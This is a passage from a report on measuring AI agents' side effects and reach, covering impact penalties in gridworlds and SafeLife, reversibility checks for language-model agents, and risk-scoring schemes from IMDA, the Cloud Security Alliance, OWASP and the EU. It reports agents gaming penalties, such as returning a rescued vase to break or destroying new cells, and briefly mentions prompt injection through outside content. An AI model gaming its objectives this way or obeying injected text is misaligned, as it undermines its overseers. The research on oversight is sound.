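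An inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another gridworld, the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off the belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase differs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase survives. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. An agent without a penalty scored 0.98 in this gridworld.

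Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the environment would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized only once for each action, so it receives no further penalty after rescuing a vase. Comparing only the next moment would miss delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent places it on the belt and leaves. Both teams therefore simulated what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, with and without the latest action, and compared the two futures.

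| Baseline | What the agent may do wrong | What this could look like in an office |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Block other people's changes | It deletes emails that arrive during the run |
| Inaction | Undo its own good work | It renews an expiring insurance policy, reports success and cancels the policy |
| Stepwise inaction | Cause harm that stopping would also have caused | Halfway through a database transfer that would corrupt records if it stopped, it corrupts them itself |

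Stepwise inaction is a flawed baseline because doing nothing is not always safe. Amodei and colleagues had noted that a robot carrying a heavy box should not suddenly stop. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it while driving. Using "keep following the road" as the baseline could fix this, but someone would then have to define a safe default for every task.

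Turner and colleagues compared the designs in five gridworlds. AUP with stepwise inaction behaved as desired in all five, and relative reachability in three. The difference comes mostly from the baseline and from whether gains count, because Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability with an inaction baseline and counted only losses. Krakovna and colleagues later gave both measures the stepwise baseline, and both did well in all three gridworlds where they tried it. These worlds were built to expose known failures, so passing them is a minimum requirement. Stepwise inaction still remained in use, for instance in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

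### SafeLife

Each gridworld had only a few squares and one possible side effect. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a much harder test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and a small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red cells, then heads for an exit. Green patterns in its way don't affect its score, so damage to them is a side effect.

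To get a baseline for scoring the damage, Wainwright and Eckersley ran a copy of each level without the agent for as long as the agent's run had lasted, then recorded where the cells were over the next 1,000 steps. They did the same after the agent's own run, averaged the cell positions in each case, and calculated how much they would have to move, add or remove cells to make the two averages match. Averaging was necessary because some levels contain "spawners", which produce yellow cells at random, so even two undisturbed runs differ by about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect.

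The score was used only for testing. In training, the agent received the simplest penalty, λ for every cell that differed from the starting state. This worked somewhat on levels without spawners. With λ at 1, damage to green patterns fell from 0.35 to 0.21 when the task was to create patterns, and the share of the task completed fell from 0.48 to 0.42. When the task was to remove patterns, damage fell from 0.27 to 0.19 and completion from 0.76 to 0.70.

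On removal tasks with spawners, a λ of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow cells from 0.09, no more than the random variation, to 0.91. The agent was destroying new growth to bring the level closer to its starting state, as with the sushi, and a typical run lengthened from 131 steps to 988. In a third kind of level, where the agent only had to reach the exit, a λ of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

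Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The levels have billions of states, far too many for the original method, so they used a single auxiliary goal. A small network learned to compress the view of the level into one number, and the goal was to make that number large, whatever it represented. They compared the AUP agent with one trained the same way without a penalty and another trained with the penalty for changed cells.

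| Task | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty | Task reward with AUP, relative to no penalty | Penalty for changed cells, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy levels | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
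| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The crude penalty, which counts changed cells, prevented more damage than AUP on two of the three tasks without spawners. Nothing moves on those levels unless the agent disturbs it, so the count comes very close to the damage being measured. The penalty became useless once something else was also changing the level. An office is more like the level with spawners, since colleagues and customers change its records all day.

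AUP's results were good for 2020, but they leave doubts about why it worked. The reasoning behind the method implies that more auxiliary goals should protect more of what matters, and in the early gridworlds they did. In SafeLife, four or eight goals did worse than one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They also tested the agents on the same levels used for training. Setting λ well above the default made the agent stop moving, which avoided side effects but also kept it from doing its task.

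### Impact measures and language-model agents

The gridworld agents used lookup tables or perfect models of their world, and the SafeLife agents were small neural networks trained from scratch. Few researchers have applied impact measures to agents built on language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's sum of differences from a safe default action, but computes it from scores given by weaker models that review each proposal. The sum therefore measures how concerning those models rate the proposal, rather than the options lost. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), so far only a research agenda, proposes protecting a supervisor's options to intervene in a growing group of agents, whereas AUP protects the options of one agent. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures an agent's influence over its environment,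 but mainly as a sign of capability, and recommends separate safety checks.

Both formulas need a model of the environment that predicts what each action leads to, and a company's software doesn't come with one as a gridworld does. Language models could perhaps write such models. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The language models ran with their reasoning switched off, and some of the mismatches may be harmless, such as splitting one state into two. Still, an office is much harder to describe than a simple game, and a penalty computed on a wrong model would protect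 the wrong options.

Recent work on language-model agents has taken up one part of the older idea, whether an action can be undone. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) listed by hand which tools reverse which others. Before an agent changes anything, their program searches for a sequence of calls that would restore the previous state. It scores the sequence by its weakest step, where an irreversible step scores 0, an exact reversal scores 1, and a cancellation that costs a fee scores somewhere in between. The program blocks the agent's action if the score is below 0.8.

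The experiment tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five did worse on the shop tasks. The score rewards finishing the task correctly, so it doesn't measure how much harm the program prevented. Some of the gains may also come from blocking many calls rather than from judging well which ones to block.

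### What carries over to real systems

A count of touched systems can overstate or understate an agent's side effects, and measuring the departure from a baseline corrects for both. An agent can touch a lot without leaving a lasting change. If the assistant opens thirty customer records, puts a tentative booking in ten calendars while it looks for a free hour, and then removes all ten, its footprint is forty resources, but the final state is the same as the initial one. Forty is far too high as a measure of side effects, though the footprint is still worth knowing because a colleague may have seen a booking and turned down another meeting.

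Judging a change by where it happens in the software can also be misleading. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels the tools of a simulated office by what they do to the world. Moving a calendar event is a "write", which someone can correct later. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it is "destructive", like deleting an event, because the recipients have read it. In the meeting task, the assistant therefore made one change it could take back and one it could not, but a list of changed records would not distinguish them.

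Conversely, a single change can remove many later options. No weighted sum could correctly score the loss of the company database and its backup, because losing either one is a nuisance but losing both is a disaster. Relative reachability captures this difference without anyone assigning a weight to either copy. Suppose that someone can always restore either copy from the other, and that we ignore how long this takes. There are four states, depending on which copies exist. If only one copy is lost, the company can restore it from the other, so all four states remain reachable and the penalty is 0. If both are lost, three of the four states are unreachable and the penalty is 0.75.

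That calculation required four states and a rule about who can restore what. Like GuardedAct's formula, it would give 0 to an agent that sent the whole database to a stranger, unless each state's description included what the stranger knows.

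## Scoring schemes used by governments and security bodies

A bank or ministry that must soon decide whether to let an agent into its systems rarely has a model of what each action would lead to, but it does have people who know the systems. Several governments and security bodies have written questions for these people to answer, usually including one about how much the agent can reach. The answers lead to a judgement, a score or a tier, which determines how closely somebody supervises the agent.

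A scoring scheme turns expert judgement into a rule. How far to trust it depends on who chose the weights, whether two people using it would give the same answers, and whether anyone has compared its scores with later losses.

### Questions without weights

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5, is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents. It names five factors that affect the likelihood of harm and five that affect its impact. Access to external systems is the only factor on both lists. IMDA uses "external" to mean outside the organisation, such as a supplier's ordering service or the open web.

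External access raises the impact because an agent that sends data out can leak it or disrupt the other system with too many requests. It also raises the likelihood because an agent that reads outside content may come across an attacker's instructions. A single connection can affect one of these much more than the other. For example, an agent that reads a public news feed can do little to the feed, but the feed can carry hostile text. Converting the likelihood and impact lists into numbers and multiplying them would count external access twice. If it doubled both likelihood and impact, the risk would quadruple. That may be right for the open web, but it's probably too much for the news feed.

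IMDA considers breadth again under the scope of the agent's actions, where it asks whether the agent can only read or can also write, and whether it can take few actions or many. Its example of "many" is an agent with a single general-purpose tool that can operate a computer and navigate any interface. IMDA treats reversibility separately, and it too contrasts scheduling a meeting with sending an email.

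The separate questions are useful because any one of them can be misleading on its own. Of the two agents compared earlier, agent A, with its ten public sources, looks worse on external access, because agent B's one credential is for the company's own production database. B looks worse on sensitive data, writing and reversibility. IMDA gives no weights for combining the answers, so two assessors could agree on every answer and still disagree about which agent is riskier.

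The framework includes a case study of Dayos, an office automation software company that replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos first combined three factors itself, scoring every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
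| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections, wrong mappings between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

Dayos scores actions instead of counting the systems an agent can reach. A count would not have helped, because one agent receives every ticket and can reach the same number of systems for a password reset as for a production deployment. The scores still depend on how somebody draws the categories. Access requests are in the first group and permission changes are in the last, although granting access often means changing a permission. Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates for the three groups,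 so the case shows that a company can run such a scheme, but not that the scheme sorted the tickets correctly.

### Multiplying ranks

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, does combine its factors into a number. Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) defines

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

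Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system, and autonomy is how far the system can act without human approval. Permission is how broadly and deeply the system can read, write, execute or delegate. Impact, or "impact radius", is the most harm that a single adverse scenario could plausibly cause.

Breadth affects three of the four factors. The autonomy score rises if the system uses tools across several systems, the permission score includes breadth by definition, and assessors are supposed to judge the impact radius in light of the permissions and autonomy they have granted. Suppose a company makes one change, connecting an agent to more systems, and an assessor raises all three scores from 2 to 3 as a result. The product then more than triples (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4).

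The scheme's text describes a five-point scale for each factor, but the printed scale runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high). In one worked example, an agent that can change access permissions in a live system gets ranks of 3, 2, 3 and 3 and a total of 48, but the product of those ranks is 54. No four ranks between 1 and 3 multiply to 48, but ranks on a five-point scale can (4 × 3 × 2 × 2, for example), so the figure may come from an earlier draft. The same 48 had appeared a few weeks earlier in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025). The scheme has low, medium and high tiers but no numerical limits between them, so an assessor can't tell which tier a score of 16 belongs to.

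Even if the Alliance corrected all this, the scheme would have a more basic problem, which is that multiplying the ratings can give the same score to agents with different risks. Suppose a helper for moving data between systems has wide permissions and a large impact radius (4 each on the five-point scale), but a person approves every step and the company could manage without it (1 each). Its score is 4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 16. A customer-service chatbot that issues small refunds and gets a 2 on everything also scores 16 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). But the helper's safety depends almost entirely on the person approving its steps. If that person starts clicking "yes" without reading, the helper's real autonomy is 4 and its score should be 64.

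The tie also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the labels. Ranks give only an order, so a 4 is higher than a 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as much. Any other increasing numbers would record the same judgements equally well.

| Labels for the five ranks | Data-moving helper | Refund chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 16 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 8 × 8 × 1 × 1 = 64 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 |
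| 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 × 5 × 1 × 1 = 25 | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 |

On the printed three-point scale, the helper's two high ranks would be 3s and its score would be 9. If the chatbot kept its 2s, it would still score 16 and would now look riskier than the helper. The order reverses even though the assessor has not changed their mind about either system. A product of ranks gives a dependable order only when one system ranks at least as high as the other on every factor, and in that case the ranks already show the order without being multiplied.

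This objection doesn't apply to the formulas that multiply a probability by a loss, because a 2% chance is twice a 1% chance. With ranks, how much an improvement lowers the score depends on the numbers used as labels. Lowering a factor from 2 to 1 halves the CBRA score, while lowering it from 5 to 4 cuts it by only a fifth. The Alliance says a strength of the formula is that small improvements to guardrails or permissions can cut the total substantially. The size of that cut comes from multiplying the ranks and doesn't measure how much harm the improvements prevent.

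The Alliance recognises that equal totals can hide different risks, and tells assessors to "retain the vector", meaning the four separate ranks. These ranks distinguish the helper from the chatbot, so their product is mainly a way to sort a long list.

### Limiting what breadth can add

If a score adds up tools instead of multiplying ranks, a long list of harmless tools can swamp everything else. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, set out to prevent this in a score for agents at financial institutions. Their test case is an agent that indexes logs and documents with 60 read-only tools. On their scales it has an impact I of 2 out of 10 and an autonomy A of 1 out of 5. A simple formula that multiplies these and adds half a point per tool would give 2 + 30 = 32, and nearly all of that would come from the length of the tool list. They use a capped sum instead:

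T = min(Σ w × n, 20), summed over the four classes of tool

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Here n is the number of tools of each class in the agent's declared toolset, whether or not it uses them, so T is a weighted measure of granted access. The weight w is 0.5 for a tool that reads internal data, 1 for one that reads from an outside service, 2.5 for one that makes reversible changes and 5 for one that makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers. The indexer's tools add up to 30, the cap reduces this to 20, and R is 1.2 + 8 = 9.2. Tier 2 starts at 15.2 and Tier 1, the strictest, at 28.5, so the indexer stays in Tier 3. Since the tool term never adds more than 8, tools alone cannot move an agent from Tier 3 to a stricter tier.

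Narayanan and Nagaraj also make the stronger claim that tool breadth alone "can never lift an agent's tier", but their own inventory of 17 simulated agents contradicts it. The cap stops breadth from dominating the score, but breadth can still decide the tier of an agent near a boundary. One agent, which reports on capital, has an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 4, which contribute 24 points. Its tools add 5, and the total of 29 puts it in Tier 1. If we remove the tool term and keep the tier limits the same, 7 of the 17 agents drop a tier. The capital reporter would still be in Tier 1, with a score of 28.6, if it instead had 23 harmless tools that only read internal data. Merging two of those tools into one would lower its score to 28.4 and move it to Tier 2, without changing what it can do.

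The cap also hides differences between agents with many dangerous tools. Four irreversible tools reach the cap of 20, so any more add nothing. Below the cap, the weights can still mislead. Agent A's ten public sources give a T of 10, while agent B's one destructive credential gives 5 if we treat it as one irreversible tool. The formula ranks B higher only because of the other term. If both have an autonomy of 5, and A has an impact of 1 and B of 10, then A scores 7 and B scores 32. The ranking therefore depends on the impact score, which a business manager assigns and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns.

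OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives breadth a small share by design. Its AIVSS scores a particular flaw in an agent, not the agent as a whole. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the version described here to March 2026. An assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS score, the security industry's standard rating of severity from 0 to 10, and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

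uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation

Each of the ten factors, which include tools, autonomy, memory and the ability to change identity, is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. An agent gets 0 for tools if it has none or its tools are read-only, 0.5 if it can write within tight limits, and 1 if it has broad, powerful tools such as control of a cloud account. The threat value is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.

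In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker feeds instructions to an agent that can generate and run code inside a company. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factors add up to 9, so the score rises by 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52 and rounds to 9.9. If the tools factor were 0 instead of 1, the result would still round to 9.9. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5, the tools factor can change the result by at most about half a point.

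Reach affects the result more through the CVSS score itself, which includes separate ratings for damage to systems beyond the one with the flaw. OWASP tells assessors to base these ratings on everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools, its chains of delegation and its communication with other agents. Assessors have to work out for themselves what this reachable set contains.

The mitigation value affects the score far more than the tools factor does. It is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. With strong safeguards, the example's score falls from 9.9 to 6.6, and no flaw can score above 6.7, which is in the medium band. OWASP says the 0.67 came from "framework design consensus" and is provisional until organisations report how well their safeguards work.

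OWASP warns users not to average scores and tells them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. The same caution applies to the ten factors used to calculate the score, since they are also ranks. Adding them up assumes that long-term memory adds as much danger as broad authority over a company's cloud systems.

### Tools in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act refers to the tools a model can use but does not score them. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a class defined in Article 51. The European Commission can also place an individual model in this class. In doing so, it must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used in training, but the annex does not weight them. Under Recital 111, which explains the provision, the Commission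 makes an "overall assessment" of factors that include the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to".

The European Commission goes a little further in its published answers about agents, writing that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in such a designation. It does not specify how many tools, or what kind, would be decisive, and it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

The criterion also applies to a model rather than to a particular agent. A model has no fixed set of tools, because each company that builds an agent on it chooses what to connect. The same model could run the office assistant with its four systems and a coding agent that controls a whole cloud account. A regulator could assess the model's reach from the tools that the provider supplies with it or from those that customers typically add, and the two assessments could differ greatly.

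### Agreement between raters

Most of these schemes have little or no evidence behind their weights, and only AIVSS has a direct test of whether raters agree.

| Scheme | Who set the weights | Do raters agree? |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Nobody; each organisation decides | No test reported |
| CBRA | A working group of the Cloud Security Alliance; the four factors count equally | No test reported |
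| *Recursive Governance* | Narayanan and Nagaraj, who chose the cap for a simulation | No test reported |
| AIVSS | The OWASP project; the ten factors count equally | Mostly, in one study |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Nobody; the Commission makes an overall assessment | One institution decides |

The AIVSS test comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of Google's protocol for agent payments. After one rater had scored the threats to the protocol, eight others from universities and industry rated a sample of 25. All eight rated five of these threats, and each of the other 20 went to four raters. They filled in the CVSS ratings and the ten factors without calculating a score, so they could not steer towards a particular result. Their answers gave the same severity band as the first rater's in 111 of 120 cases.

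That is a high rate, but raters can often agree by chance if most threats fall into the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. With only 25 threats, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, or from moderate to nearly perfect agreement. The raters also had an easier task than a company's assessor would, because Aviv and colleagues had already identified the threats and told them which arrangement of agents and tools to assume for each. An assessor at a company has to find out what the agent can reach before rating it, and two assessors may miss different connections.

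People agree less when judging how strong a safeguard is. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated security controls from 0 to 3 using the same fixed set of evidence. They gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 29. They disagreed most where documents described a control but no separate, inspectable evidence supported it. The same problem arises when scoring agents with CBRA, which lowers the autonomy score only for guardrails that a company enforces, because a written policy requiring human approval may not be enforced.

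Because CBRA multiplies its four factor scores, assessors who differ by only one level on each factor can reach very different totals. If one assessor gave a system four 2s and another gave it four 3s, their CBRA scores would be 16 and 81. If two assessors matched on each factor 60% of the time, independently of the other factors, they would match on all four only 13% of the time. The agreement rate used here comes from a different questionnaire, so these figures illustrate the danger but don't measure how consistently assessors apply CBRA.

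Raters who agree perfectly on a score can still be wrong, since they may all be applying the same flawed formula. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for rating software flaws and found little or no agreement between them after sorting their scores into levels. The systems partly measure different things, so this doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. But the OWASP project is adapting one of them, a decision-tree method called SSVC, for use alongside AIVSS, so a company that uses both may have to choose between conflicting advice.

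None of the five schemes comes with a comparison of its results against later losses. Aviv and colleagues could not have made one, because the payment protocol had no complete public deployment at the time. Narayanan and Nagaraj used simulated agents, and they recommend calibrating the cap on operational data.

### Setting the level of review

Defenders of such schemes can answer that they are meant for matching controls to risk, not for predicting losses. The Cloud Security Alliance wants security teams to use CBRA to "right-size" their controls, so that a harmless pilot gets quick approval and a dangerous agent gets thorough scrutiny. In one of the Alliance's illustrations, a company applies 150 of the more than 240 controls in its catalogue to a medium-risk system and all of them to a high-risk one. CBRA deliberately starts from the worst case rather than from how often things go wrong.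 A coarse score may be good enough for choosing controls, since any sensible scheme will separate a tool that suggests marketing text from an agent that can rewrite access rules. A company that reviews both in the same way will spend too much effort on the tool or too little on the agent.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a score of 48 predicts nothing in particular. It also explains why simply comparing scores with losses could mislead. If high-scoring agents get more controls and the controls work, those agents may cause no more harm than low-scoring ones. Scores and losses would then look unrelated even though the scheme had worked. A fair test would compare agents with different scores under the same controls.

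The answer works less well for agents with middling scores. Somebody still has to decide which of them get the lighter review, and that decision can depend on how the ranks are labelled, whether two tools are merged, or which assessor filled in the form. An organisation can reduce this problem by requiring a strict review for certain answers on the form, whatever the total score. Dayos effectively does this by keeping its agent away from production deployments.

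Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of its security framework for AI, advises minimising the number of tools an agent may use and the actions it may take, but it doesn't score the number of tools. The advice needs no weights because the remaining access is always a subset of what the agent had before. But removing unnecessary tools doesn't determine how closely to watch an agent that needs all the remaining ones.

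## What tool surveys and usage data show

A scoring form covers one agent at a time. To learn about agents in general, researchers have collected the tools that developers publish, which are a rough guide to the access agents are granted. They have also studied records of agents' actions, which come closer to showing their footprint, or what they actually touch.

### A census of published tools

*How are AI agents used?*, a census by Stein at the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools came from 19,388 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. One server usually covers one service, such as a calendar or a payment company.

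Stein searched GitHub for projects that described themselves as MCP servers and added the servers listed in the Smithery registry, which gave 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars and entries without clearly described tools, and used a language model to filter out documentation and unrelated code. About a quarter of the candidates remained.

The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labelled each remaining tool as perception, reasoning or action. It also labelled each server as general-purpose or narrow (limited to a particular environment), and that label applied to every tool on the server. Finally, it matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The tool's level of stakes came from an O\*NET survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and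 money.

People with advanced degrees in machine learning checked samples of 100 items each. They agreed with the model on 81% of the labels for perception, reasoning and action, and on 72% of the labels for generality. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.7 for the first label but only 0.3 for generality. The labels therefore distinguish reading from acting fairly reliably, but are less reliable for distinguishing narrow tools from general-purpose ones.

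Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, two public software package registries. The download data cover 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools. Over the whole period, the tools people downloaded differed a lot from the tools developers published.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
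| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (may be any of the three above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

The share of action tools in monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. (A caption in the institute's summary puts the starting point at 24%.) Among servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, while their share of published servers stayed near 21%, so the change came from what people chose to install rather than what developers built. Of the downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% involved action tools, such as control of a browser or a whole computer. There is no sensible upper limit on the number of systems these general-purpose tools could reach.

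Download counts, however, don't measure how often a tool is called. Someone who installs a server once and uses it ten thousand times adds one download, while an automated system that sets up a fresh machine for every job adds one each time. Remote servers and the connectors built into chatbots add none. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. IT tools made up about 80% of the uses counted by Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads, so the download figures seem to lean somewhat towards programmers.

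The action share also depends on Stein's rule of counting one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a browser server offers 5 tools for reading pages and 15 for clicking, typing and so on. Each installation then adds 5 uses of perception tools and 15 of action tools, even if the agent only ever reads. If the developer merged the 15 action tools into one, the server's action share would fall from 75% to 17% with no change in what an agent could do. Because of this same unit problem, the 65% does not measure the share of agents' actions that change something.

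### Why the census sorts tools instead of counting them

Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools grew about 36-fold from 4,888. This growth is very weak evidence about the reach of any particular agent. For example, an agent that already has a calendar tool gains no new abilities when developers publish fifty more.

Stein asks what kind of action each tool permits, because one tool that controls a mouse adds more to an agent's reach than fifty calendar tools. Stein also says that a large range of possible actions is not itself a harm.

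The measure of stakes is weaker than the other two because it scores occupations rather than individual tools. By this measure, most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration, and finance has more high-stakes tools than the general pattern would predict. But a tool that deletes a company's production database would most naturally match systems administration, and so count as medium-stakes. The measure can also overstate stakes. Stein notes that tools in high-stakes occupations tend to help with the less serious parts of the job, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions.

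Stein measured payments more directly, by having the model read each server's description and grade it on a scale from viewing past payments to sending money with no third party involved. The number of servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. (The institute's summary gives 46, rising to over 1,200 by January 2026.) This 34-fold rise is roughly the same as for tools of all kinds, so payment tools may only have kept pace with the rest. A financial regulator could still care more about the absolute number, especially since many of the new tools send cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover. The institute developed the monitoring with the Bank of England.

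### A larger collection, and what it counts

Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) covers 696,291 tools, almost four times Stein's total. Cohere, an AI company, gathered them in May 2026 from 123,069 server listings in seven public directories. Cohere searched more places than Stein did, so the difference between the totals does not measure three months of growth.

To learn which jobs developers are automating, Cohere asked a language model whether each tool carries out a whole task from O\*NET. Only 2.6% do. This low figure does not show that the tools' side effects are small, because a tool that deletes files can do a lot of damage without completing a whole task.

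The leftover tools are more informative about reach because they show what a tool count measures. Cohere grouped them into 1,136 categories of work, and 693 of these were familiar tasks cut into smaller pieces. For the task "maintain configuration control", the collection holds dozens of tools, each for one component. The collection also contains duplication, with more than a thousand tools matching one graphic design task, generating images with software. An agent with a thousand of these tools would score a thousand times higher on a tool count than an agent with one, but could do little more.

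Both collections leave out the tools that companies build for their own systems and never publish. Cohere thinks these are more often for back-office work. If so, the missing tools are the ones most likely to have access to customer databases and ledgers. That access matters more for side effects than access to a public weather service.

### Reading an agent's code

A census of tools doesn't show which combination a particular agent has. One way to learn what that agent can do is to read the code that runs it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and scored each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes.

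Two of the attributes, actions and environment, concern impact. For actions, an agent scores lowest if it can only converse, in the middle if it has preset tools, and highest if it can run code. For environment, it scores lowest if its access to the internet, memory and computing power is limited, in the middle if it runs inside a container (a sealed-off area of the machine), and highest if it can reach both the internet and the machine. The other three attributes concern oversight. They cover whether the interaction between agents has a fixed course or a limit, whether the agents consult a person, and whether anybody can see what they are doing.

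The raters look for particular settings. For example, AutoGen has a setting that turns code execution off, and an application without it gets the highest score for actions. Eight of the ten applications got the highest score for actions, and seven got it for environment. The method doesn't require running the agent, so it is cheap, it can't cause an accident, and developers can use it before release.

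Three researchers scored the applications, and their agreement across all attributes was 0.64 after correction for chance. For actions, the attribute closest to reach, it was only 0.30. Cihon and colleagues explain that a developer can add custom tools or a second framework, so the code that determines what an agent can do may be scattered. The raters also had trouble with environment (0.60), because an agent in a restricted setting may reach beyond it by calling other systems.

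The code doesn't show everything that affects an agent's reach. The same office assistant could run, with identical code, on an account that has access to one list of customers or on an administrator's account that has access to the whole company. Cihon and colleagues list other gaps that appear only at run time. An agent may behave unexpectedly in a complicated environment, adjust to what its users say, depend on outside data that changes, or alter its environment in ways that affect what it does next. Even a correct score can mislead about reach. An agent in a container gets a middle score for environment, but AutoGen's container can still use the open internet by default, so it protects the machine the agent runs on but not other people's machines.

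Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, used a program to scan 2,562 MCP servers for calls to sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%), file functions in 613 (24%) and memory functions in 25 (1%). Like the nine capability surfaces described earlier, these figures show which kinds of resource a server uses but not how many systems it can reach. The scan also skipped third-party libraries, so it missed any sensitive calls made through them.

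*AgentBound* (2025) generated a list of capabilities for each of 48 servers and checked it against a list that a person had written. The two agreed on 787 of 816 entries, or 96%, but only 28 of the 48 generated lists were entirely right. Agreement of 96% is excellent for a survey of the ecosystem. The number of entirely correct lists matters more for a promise that an agent cannot touch the payroll, because one missing entry is enough to make that promise false.

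For some agent software, developers' declarations are an easier but unreliable measure of reach, because nothing enforces them. A "skill" is a bundle of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, and its author can list the permissions it uses. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), this list doesn't restrict the skill, which can reach far more than it lists. Android phone apps commonly requested permissions they didn't need, but the phone stopped them from using any they hadn't requested. Adding up declared permissions therefore gives an upper bound on what a phone app can reach, but at best a lower bound for a skill.

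### What agents do with their tools

A company that runs a model can see the tool calls its customers' agents make. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 calls from the company's public developer interface, made in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude, Anthropic's model, scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

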